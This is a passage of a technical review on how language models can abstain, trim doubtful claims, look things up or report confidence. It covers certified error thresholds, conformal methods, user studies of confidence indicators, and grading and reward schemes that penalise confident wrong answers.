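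Calibration does save labelling work. Chow showed how to compute the error rate from the rejection rates alone. For example, if 300 answers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, about 30 will be wrong, and nobody has to mark them to find out.

### Risk and coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the penalties in Chow's rule are often hard to choose. Their example is a self-driving car that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. They prefer to set a limit on selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, and then accept as many answers as that limit allows.

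Chow's rule and a limit on selective risk can lead to different decisions about the same answer. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of error on half of all questions and a 15% chance on the other half. If abstaining is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the system should abstain on the riskier half under Chow's rule. Under a 10% limit on selective risk, it can answer everything, because the average risk is 8%. A limit on average risk can therefore allow individual answers with a risk well above the limit.

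*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) examines which combinations of risk and coverage any method could achieve, especially for systems that never make a mistake. Such a system is possible if the training labels contain no errors and the true rule is one of a known set of candidates. It keeps every candidate that fits the labelled examples and answers only when they all agree, and no other method that never errs can answer more questions.

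If the set of candidates is finite, coverage approaches 100% as the examples accumulate. If it is infinite, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that avoiding every error can mean rejecting every question, even for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. Language models don't meet these assumptions, but the result suggests that an error limit close to zero can greatly reduce coverage.

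A perfect ranking would put all the correct answers first. In the 100-question example, the system could then answer 69 questions without an error, and every further answer would be wrong. At 80% coverage, 11 of the 80 accepted answers (14%) would be wrong. The model's actual ranking is much worse, with a selective risk of 25% at only 60% coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the highest softmax probability as their main confidence score. They knew that critics objected to treating it as a probability, but argued that selection needs only "coherent *ranking* rather than absolute probability values". On ImageNet photographs, this score gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage. A more elaborate score, which measured how much the prediction varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, gave more than 20%.

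### Calibration without better selection

Luo, Wu and colleagues ran experiments to support their claim that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selection. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The model stated its confidence after each answer, and they aimed for 75% accuracy among the accepted answers.

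The model was right on just under 60% of all questions. On the validation questions where it stated a confidence of 100%, it was right 66.6% of the time. No threshold can be stricter than 100%, so selecting answers by stated confidence could not reach the goal.

Luo and colleagues then applied temperature scaling to the stated confidences, treating each one as the probability of "correct" in a choice between "correct" and "incorrect". The best temperature was about 47.9, compared with the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used for their RLHF model. It squeezed the confidences the model had actually stated, which ran from 50% to 100%, into a band from roughly 50% to 62%. By the same formula, a stated 90% becomes 51%. (A stated 100% has an infinite logit, so it has to be capped just below 100% before any temperature can change it.)

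The correction lowered the top confidence from 100% to 62%, which is much closer to the 66.6% accuracy of the answers that shared it. But it kept the answers in the same order, with the same ones tied at the top, so the risk-coverage curve did not change.

Improving calibration during training doesn't guarantee better selection either. Luo and colleagues added a penalty for miscalibration to the reward, and on questions like those in training, the model had an ECE of 0.05 and an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.51 (lower is better for both). A reward for ranking answers well, described in a later section, gave a worse ECE of 0.24 but a better area of 0.44. The area also depends on accuracy, but the models had similar accuracy when they answered every question.

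A good ranking doesn't determine where to put the threshold. On MedQA, Luo and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that gave at least 75% accuracy on the validation questions. Above its threshold, the model trained with the calibration penalty was 81.0% accurate in validation but only 72.2% accurate on the test questions. Its coverage was below 2% both times, with 17 of 21 answers correct in validation and 13 of 18 in the test. With so few answers, a threshold can easily reach 75% in validation by luck.

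### Certifying a threshold step by step

A certified threshold comes with an allowance for luck. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a procedure with four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training the model or designing the score. Record the model's confidence and whether it was right.
2. Fix a list of thresholds in advance, and start with the strictest.
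3. Find the error rate among the answers that pass the threshold, and compute an upper bound on the true rate.
4. If the bound is within the limit, move to the next lower threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The simplest upper bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If n answers pass the threshold and a share r of them are wrong, the bound is

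r + √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted risk of certifying a threshold that is actually over the limit. With δ = 0.1, 10 errors in 200 accepted answers give 0.05 + 0.087, or about 13.7%. With 50 errors in 1,000, the error rate is the same but the bound is about 8.9%. Only the larger sample certifies a limit of 10%.

The following scan uses invented numbers for 2,000 held-out questions, with a limit of 10% and δ = 0.1.

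| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 8.1% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 8.6% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 8.9% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 1,200 | 84 | 7.0% | 10.5% | Fail, stop |
| 0.75 | 1,400 | 91 | 6.5% | 9.8% | Not tested |

The system would use a threshold of 0.85 and answer half of the questions. The threshold of 0.75 would have passed, but the scan never reaches it. Because the scan stops early, the guarantee is valid without any correction for testing many thresholds. The scan can end on a threshold whose true error rate is over the limit only if the first such threshold in the scan passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. This holds even if the error rate sometimes falls as the threshold is lowered, as it does in the last row.

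The guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole. If many teams each collected their own held-out questions and ran the scan, at most 10% would get a threshold whose true selective risk exceeded the limit. The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the held-out ones.

Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it allows for any loss between 0 and 1, including partial credit. When each answer is either right or wrong, one can calculate exactly how high the true error rate could be before so few errors became less than 10% likely. For 10 errors in 200 answers, this exact binomial bound is about 7.6%, which certifies the 10% limit that Hoeffding's bound could not. With no errors, the exact bound needs 22 accepted answers to certify that limit, while Hoeffding's bound needs 150.

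Geifman and El-Yaniv used the exact bound with a faster search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds. With 5,000 labelled photographs, the search takes 13 tests, and each test uses δ/13 to keep the total chance of a false guarantee below δ, which they set at 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their classifier was 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. With its error rate guaranteed to be at most 1%, it answered 79% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong.

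The guarantee holds for any confidence score, however poor. A poor score only reduces coverage or prevents the search from finding a threshold that meets the limit.

### What conformal methods promise

Conformal risk control makes a different kind of promise, although Kotte uses the same name for the scan. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The method needs a loss that can only fall or stay the same as the system becomes stricter. Let λ be the strictness, Lᵢ(λ) the loss on held-out question i, and B the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

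(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the next question. The expected loss on that question is then at most α if the held-out questions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

The proof compares the method's λ with a hypothetical λ chosen with the loss on the next question already known. The hypothetical λ is the smallest that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 questions at or below α. Because the real loss on the next question is at most B, the method's λ is at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and its loss on that question is no higher. The hypothetical λ depends on all n + 1 questions in the same way, so its expected loss on the next question equals the expected average, which is at most α.

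Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues applied this to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) defines the loss as 1 when the model answers wrongly and 0 when it abstains or is right. Raising the confidence threshold can turn wrong answers into abstentions but never the reverse, so this loss has the required property. With 1,000 held-out questions and α = 10%, the method picks the lowest threshold at which the model answers at most 99 of them wrongly.

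The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, so it meets a 10% limit. A 10% limit on selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, would rule this system out because half of the answers users receive are wrong.

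The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out samples, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. One team's sample might give a threshold with a true rate of 12%, and another's might give one with 8%. Kotte's scan guarantees that at least 90% of teams will be within the limit, which is more useful to a team that calibrates once and then deploys the system. But conformal abstention needs a much smaller safety allowance, one extra error in the example with 1,000 questions.

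### The least a system must withhold

However good the confidence score is, a model with many wrong answers has to withhold some of them to meet a strict limit. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, α the limit on selective risk, and c the coverage. Wrong answers among those accepted make up at most αc of all questions. The withheld answers make up 1 − c, and at worst all of them are wrong. Since every wrong answer is either accepted or withheld,

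μ ≤ αc + (1 − c)

Rearranging gives c ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), so when μ is above α the share withheld is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If a model is wrong on 30% of questions and at most 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong, it has to abstain on at least 0.20/0.90, or about 22%, of questions. With a perfect ranking, it would withhold about 222 of 1,000 answers, all of them wrong, and 78 of the remaining 778 would be wrong. With a real ranking, it also withholds some correct answers, so it has to abstain more often.

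Conformal abstention has a slightly lower minimum of μ − α, or 20% in this example, because it counts wrong answers against all questions.

Kotte calculated the minimum for eight datasets. The table gives five of them, with error rates averaged over five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Error rate | Minimum abstention at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into a fixed format (JSON) | 3.3% | 0% |
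| Humanities exam questions (MMLU) | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Questions typed into a search engine (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |

A developer can compute this minimum abstention rate from a sample of marked answers before trying any selection method. The rate is lower for better models. On the news text, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had to abstain at least 35.6% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version at least 15.6%.

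With partial credit, the true minimum abstention rate can be much higher than the formula suggests. If every output has exactly 30% of its fields wrong, no selection of outputs can bring the average error down to 10%, so the system would have to abstain on everything.

### How often certification succeeds

Kotte tried to certify thresholds for 716 configurations at δ = 0.1. Each configuration combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and an error limit of 20% or less. Besides Hoeffding's bound, he used two methods that can be tighter. One is Bernstein's bound, which accounts for how much the losses vary. The other is a betting game that starts with one unit of money. The money grows with each accepted answer whose error is below the limit and shrinks with each one whose error is above it. The method certifies a threshold when the money reaches ten units, because the chance of that ever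 happening would be at most 10% if the true error rate were at or above the limit.

| Method | Configurations certified, out of 716 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 7.1% |
| Bernstein | 72 | 10.1% |
| Betting | 80 | 11.2% |

Most of the successes came where they were least needed. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 configurations in which the errors varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. In the easy cases, such as extracting data into JSON, the model typically got nearly everything right. Even with a limit of 40%, the best method certified only 28% of the configurations for finding names, 19% for exam questions and 13% for trivia and search questions.

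The certificates Kotte did obtain were reliable. Across five random splits of the data, only 1 of the 409 thresholds that the betting method certified exceeded its limit on the test questions. This is far below the 10% that δ allows, so the method could presumably have certified more.

Kotte attributes the low numbers mainly to the models' error rates, most of which were well above the limits. But the minimum abstention rate can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA it would still let the models answer 62% of questions at a 10% limit. If certification fails altogether, either the score ranks answers too poorly or there are too few held-out questions to prove that it ranks them well.

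The procedure also makes certification harder. Kotte tests thresholds that accept as few as 20 held-out answers and stops at the first failure. With 20 answers, none of the three methods can certify a 20% limit, even if every answer is right. A scan that starts there therefore fails immediately, although a lower threshold might have passed. Starting at a threshold that accepts a few hundred answers would avoid this, as long as the developer chooses it without looking at which answers are right.

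### Refinements for errors among accepted answers

Several papers from 2026 try to combine conformal risk control's small safety allowance with a limit on selective risk. This is difficult because a stricter threshold can remove correct answers as well as wrong ones, so selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises.

Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) expresses the limit on selective risk, α, as a condition on a running total. Each accepted correct answer adds α to the total, and each accepted wrong answer subtracts 1 − α. At a 10% limit, nine correct answers offset one error. Selective risk is within the limit exactly when the expected total is zero or more. LEC accepts as many held-out answers as it can while keeping the total at 1 or higher. At the 10% limit, it would allow 9 errors in 100 accepted answers, because 91 × 0.1 − 9 × 0.9 = 1. Hoeffding's bound would not certify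 100 answers at that limit even if they were all correct.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that this rule's guarantee can fail. The balance rises and falls as the threshold is lowered, and LEC takes the last point at which it is high enough, where it may be high only by chance. In a case they constructed with 25 held-out questions and a 20% limit, the exact selective risk, averaged over all possible samples, is 20.8%.

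Angelopoulos offers a more general way to handle such losses in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026). He splits the original proof into two parts. First, a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter makes the chosen threshold stable, meaning that leaving out one question can't make the result worse. Second, this stability controls the risk. For other losses, one can measure the instability and add it to the limit. Wang and colleagues point out that this addition can be large for selective risk, because one has to divide it by the coverage. If the system answers only 10% of questions, an instability of half a percentage point becomes five points.

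Another remedy is to replace each question's loss with the highest loss it would have at any stricter threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that this restores the guarantee for samples of any size but inflates the loss. The remedy does not work for LEC's balance, because a correct answer would contribute nothing at a threshold strict enough to withhold it. It could therefore never earn credit, and no number of correct answers could offset an error.

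Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, instead require the average balance to be high enough at every stricter threshold too. This guarantees the limit only as the size of the held-out sample approaches infinity. They compared several methods over 100 random splits of MedMCQA, using Qwen2.5-7B and a limit of 15%. They set δ to 0.05 for the two upper bounds.

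| How the threshold was chosen | Answers accepted | Error rate among them | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error at most 15% | 66.5% | 16.4% | 65% |
| Hoeffding's bound | 48.6% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Exact binomial bound | 54.9% | 11.6% | 1% |
| LEC | 65.2% | 14.5% | 18% |
| Lin and Dong | 62.1% | 13.7% | 7% |

Choosing a threshold by its observed error rate, with no allowance for chance, led to error rates above the limit in most splits. Coverage was about ten percentage points lower with the exact bound than with LEC, but the error rate almost never exceeded the limit.

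The figures for Lin and Dong's own method need some caution, because the experiments may have used a somewhat different rule from the formula they give. That formula requires a balance of about 0.85 at every threshold, including one that accepts a single answer, but one correct answer adds only 0.15. Taken literally, the formula would reject everything unless many answers tied for the highest score.

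Wang and colleagues' own solution starts from a strict threshold that a separate set of marked answers has shown to be safe, with a margin to spare. It then lowers the threshold to accept more held-out answers, but only as many as the margin could absorb if they were all wrong. With 1,000 held-out questions, a 20% error limit and a margin of 0.08 per question, the total margin is 80. Each error uses up 0.8 of that total, so the method can accept about 100 more answers.

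On CommonsenseQA, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a 20% error limit, this raised coverage from 67% to 78%, and 7.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. The model was wrong on about 16% of all the questions, so it could have answered every one and stayed within the limit. Starting instead from the lowest threshold that passed the safety check gave almost full coverage. On TriviaQA, the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested could answer only 0.4% of questions under the new method, compared with 35% under LEC, where its error rate was 19.9%.

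Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Learn Then Test, the general approach of testing thresholds one by one. Kotte's scan is an example of this approach. Learn Then Test gave higher coverage in 51 of 60 comparisons, and its guarantee applies with high probability to the particular threshold a developer will use.

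## Changing the answer instead of withholding it

A biography with nine true statements and one wrong date counts as a wrong answer, so a system that can only answer or abstain has to withhold all ten statements to keep the wrong date from the user. A system with low confidence can instead delete the doubtful parts, offer several answers, look the matter up, or tell the user it is unsure.

### Deleting doubtful claims

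Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced conformal factuality, which trims an answer until everything left in it is probably true. It has four steps, and in their experiments GPT-4 did the splitting and merging:

1. Split the answer into short claims that someone could check separately.
2. Give each claim a confidence score. The most effective score they tried counts how often the claim reappears in five fresh answers to the same question.
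3. Delete every claim whose score is not above a cut.
4. Merge the remaining claims into readable text without adding anything.

The method sets the cut using held-out answers whose claims people have marked as true or false. For each answer, it takes the highest score of any false claim, since a cut at that level would have left only true claims. It then sorts these scores from lowest to highest. With n held-out answers and an error limit α, the cut is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

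Suppose nine held-out answers are ranked from lowest to highest by the score of their highest-scoring false claim. Two contain no false claims, so they rank first. The other seven have scores of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. For an 80% target, the cut is the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.60. For a 90% target, it is the score at position 9, which is 0.85. Now suppose the model makes five claims about an architect.

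| Claim | Score | True? | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was an architect | 0.95 | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| She worked in California | 0.90 | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| She was born in 1931 | 0.70 | Yes | Keep | Delete |
| She designed a city hall | 0.55 | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| She won a national prize | 0.20 | No | Delete | Delete |

Both trimmed answers contain only true claims, but removing one false claim also removed one true claim at the 80% target and two at the 90% target. A 95% target would require a tenth value, and there are only nine, so the method would delete everything. A 95% target needs at least 19 held-out answers.

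If the new question comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the order. The cut removes that claim if it falls at or below the eighth value, so the chance of removal is at least 80%. Like the guarantee for conformal abstention, this one holds only on average. Mohri and Hashimoto marked 50 answers per dataset by hand and split them in half 1,000 times. The share of fully correct answers matched the target on average but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

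About 30% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Trimming raised this to 80% by deleting about half of the claims, and most biographies lost roughly that share. To leave false claims in at most 20% of the biographies by abstaining instead, a system would have to withhold at least half of them, even if it ranked them perfectly by their risk of containing a false claim. On questions that people had typed into Google, trimming deleted about a quarter of the claims and raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93%.

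Deleting a claim doesn't correct it. Asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, GPT-4 wrongly took the middle term to be i and answered 3i. The method removed that step and left i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which is correct but leaves the user to finish the sum. (The answer is i.)

### A different target for each question

An error guarantee that holds on average can hide large differences between topics. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had GPT-3.5 write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single cutoff for everyone, the error rate varied with the number of visitors to a person's page. They therefore let the cutoff vary with features of the question and fitted it to meet the error limit in each of several groups chosen in advance. This keeps more claims about well-known people and fewer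 about obscure ones.

They also let the target vary. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, their system deleted nearly the whole answer at a 90% target but kept almost all of it at 63%. The system picks a target for each question that should preserve at least 70% of the claims, and it reports that target to the user as a probability. On a collection of medical questions, these probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%.

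The guarantee then becomes a form of calibration. Among answers with a reported probability of 70–80%, between 70% and 80% should contain no false claims. The user gets a fuller answer, but in the shingles case there is a 37% chance that something in it is wrong, and the user doesn't know which part.

Better confidence scores let a system keep more detail at the same accuracy target. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores, weighting them to keep as many claims as possible. At a 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. Some of the deleted claims may still have been true. GPT-3.5 marked the medical claims by checking whether a reference answer supported them, and a reference answer can leave out true facts.

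### True but empty

A trimmed answer can contain only true statements and still fail to answer the question. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that even a blank answer counts as a success under the usual measure, because it contains no false claims. They suggest also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, how many of those are fully correct, and whether the remaining text contains enough information to work out the answer.

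These measures make a large difference in the results of *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026). Rehman and Yeh let OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia up to three times before answering, then filtered its claims. The table covers 60 of the Google questions. Its last two columns are calculated from the paper's reported averages.

| Target | Answers with any claim left | Fully supported, among those | Fully supported, counting blanks | Fully supported and not blank, of all answers |
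|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 83% | 62% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 92% | 43% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 98% | 15% |

At the strictest target, 98% of answers pass the usual test, but 83% of all answers are blank. The share that pass and are not blank (last column) fell from 65% to 15%. Deleting an unsupported claim can turn a flawed answer into a sound one, but the filter blanked many more good answers than it repaired. On TriviaQA the fall was smaller, from 85% to 49%.

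The small sample explains part of the loss. Rehman and Yeh set each cut with 30 held-out answers, and for a 95% target that puts the cut at the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the sample. A single unsupported claim with a high score can then leave most answers empty. The score was also crude, because it measured how closely a claim resembled the retrieved passages and how closely those passages matched the search query. A false claim on the right topic can score high on both. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Rehman and Yeh advise developers to choose the target according to how much abstention and lost information an application can tolerate.

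### Returning several candidates

A system can also return a set of answers that probably includes a good one, instead of shortening a single answer. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) build such a set in *Conformal Language Modeling* by sampling answers one at a time. They discard a sample if the model gives it too low a probability or if it is too similar to one already in the set. They stop when a score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. They use Learn Then Test on held-out questions to set the thresholds for probability, similarity and the set's score.

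Samples are not independent, because a model that has learned a wrong date tends to repeat it. If they were independent and each had a 30% chance of being right, a set of seven would contain a correct answer 92% of the time. If sets of 20 samples too often contain no acceptable answer, no threshold setting can meet the limit, and the method returns nothing.

With a 10% limit, the method guarantees that at least 90% of the sets contain at least one acceptable answer, apart from a small chance that the held-out sample was misleading. It doesn't identify the acceptable answer, and the other six in a set of seven may all be wrong. In an example from Quach and colleagues, a model drafts reports on a chest X-ray. The first two drafts mention problems the patient doesn't have, and the third is acceptable. A radiologist looking at the X-ray could pick the third, but a patient given seven different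 doses for a medicine wouldn't know which one to take. Quach and colleagues therefore add a separate procedure that picks out individual sentences likely to be correct, with its own error limit.

In tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia, the average failure rate stayed within the limit. Automatic checks determined which outputs were acceptable. For example, an X-ray report passed if a program assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. None of the three models had been through preference training, which tends to make a model's samples more alike. A post-trained model might need many more samples to produce a substantively different answer, or might never produce one.

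### Looking things up when confidence is low

Low confidence can also trigger a search for more information. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer TriviaQA questions from memory. If its confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved documents, had the model answer again, and returned the answer with the higher confidence. They tested the original model and a version with extra supervised fine-tuning on seven tasks, including TriviaQA.

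| Model | Threshold | Questions looked up | Accuracy gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 |
| Original | 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 |
| Original | Always look up | 100% | 17.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.2 | 19.4% | 8.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.7 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuned | Always look up | 100% | 19.8 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model got 95% of the possible gain from 58% of the lookups. Looking up the same number of questions at random would have gained about 11 points instead of 19.

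The original model's confidences were mostly close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed how many questions it looked up. A threshold of 0.999 might have separated more of the questions, but Xie and colleagues report no results between 0.9 and always looking up. Fine-tuning also improved the ranking, raising the AUROC on these questions from 0.83 to 0.91. The fine-tuned model gained more from looking up 19% of questions than the original did from looking up 22%.

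Retrieval can supply a correct answer that the model didn't have, which neither abstaining nor deleting can do. But this procedure doesn't guarantee a limit on errors. Even at the 0.7 threshold, the fine-tuned model was wrong on about 29% of the questions, so a system that has to meet a strict limit would also need to abstain after some searches. Xie and colleagues suggest also using low confidence to start a longer chain of thought, call a larger model or ask a person.

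### Telling the user

A system can also give its full answer and add a phrase such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Deciding when to search requires only a good ranking, but choosing words that match confidence also requires calibration, because readers take "probably" to mean a rough range of probabilities. They may not agree on the range. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people differ widely in what they count as "very confident".

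Percentages are ambiguous too. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

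In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw no indicator, and others saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence shown by a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with wording that matched the confidence level. These signs appeared equally with right and wrong answers. For the plant question, the confident wording began "Plant experts agree", and the hedged version included a note that few sources gave the same instructions, along with advice to double-check.

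Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers with signs of high confidence averaged 3.77, and those with signs of low confidence averaged 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same small amount, so an arbitrary sign of confidence influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right. Even answers with low-confidence signs, which included a plain "30%", averaged above the middle of the scale.

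Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator made no measurable difference to their trust in the chatbot or their overall impression of it. Indicators could still be useful before people learn the truth, when they are deciding whether to check an answer. At that stage, the experiment measured participants' opinions but not their decisions. Each participant also saw only one answer, so they had no chance to learn whether the indicators were reliable.

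Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence sign and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The difference is probably partly because high-confidence signs had raised trust to begin with. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be better, since people consider following bad advice worse than ignoring good advice. But an indicator that deliberately understates confidence is also miscalibrated, and users who noticed this might start to ignore its warnings.

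## The view that training and grading should change

Filters, thresholds and warnings deal with a model's overconfidence after training has produced it. Some researchers instead want developers to stop rewarding overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues start with the tests that developers use to compare models.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining always scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is.

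Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model abstains, and the other guesses and is right 10% of the time. The model that guesses scores 64 and the model that abstains scores 60, although the guessing model gave 36 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions the grader may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some false statements. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a confident wrong answer as correct.

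On this argument, a separate test for false statements would not be enough, because a model that abstains when it doesn't know the answer would score better on that test but worse on all the others. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing. The argument also applies directly to RLVR, whose reward typically follows the same scoring.

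### A penalty with a stated threshold

The proposed repair is to choose a threshold t and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, exceeds the threshold t, so the model should otherwise abstain. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining. The penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The preprint lists 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

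The table applies these penalties to the 100-question example from the first section, where 45 of the 60 answers given with 95% confidence were right, as were 24 of the 40 given with 65% confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty | Answer everything | Answer only the 60 | Abstain every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 38 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −24 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −210 | −90 | 0 |

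At a threshold of 0.9, a model that answered based on its own 95% confidence would answer 60 questions and lose 90 points. Only 75% of those answers are right, so a calibrated model would have 75% confidence in them, abstain, and lose nothing.

Some human exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as India's JEE entrance exam does and the American SAT once did. Researchers have also used such penalties in tests of language models, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold and the penalty, so that a single model can adjust and do best at every threshold. Otherwise, heavier penalties favor more cautious models, and the choice of penalty is open to dispute.

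They also want the penalties added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software, because developers compete on those benchmarks.

### Adding a calibration penalty to the reward

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to training. The model writes an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence s. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

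- a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − s)²
- a wrong answer earns −s²

For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − s)²] − (1 − p)s² = p² − (s − p)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence s equals p, and that maximum is p². If an answer is right 60% of the time, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 95% gives about 0.24. Greater accuracy still increases the reward, because raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the maximum expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

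RLCR's reward turns out to be an average of Kalai and colleagues' scores over many thresholds. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, build on earlier work to prove a general link of this kind. Stating a confidence of c amounts to answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the average score for a right answer is

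∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and the average for a wrong answer is −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c², which are exactly RLCR's payoffs. These weights favour low thresholds, so the incentive is weak at the top of the scale. Claiming 100% for answers that are right 90% of the time reduces the expected reward only from 0.81 to 0.80.

Several teams have trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own methods. The table gives results from Luo and colleagues (who ran the MedQA experiment), Ma and colleagues, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. In each row, the training and test questions are of the same general kind.

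| Team | Model and task | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | Qwen2.5-7B, facts from several paragraphs | Similar | Similar | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Ma | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Fan | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.199 | 0.159 |
| Fan | Qwen3-8B, programming | 58.1% | 55.3% | 0.182 | 0.075 |

RLCR reduced the calibration error every time, though by very different amounts, and it usually lowered accuracy slightly. The largest loss was on the 2024 AIME problems, where Ma and colleagues measured 32.8% accuracy with RLCR and 40.0% without it, but that exam has only 30 problems.

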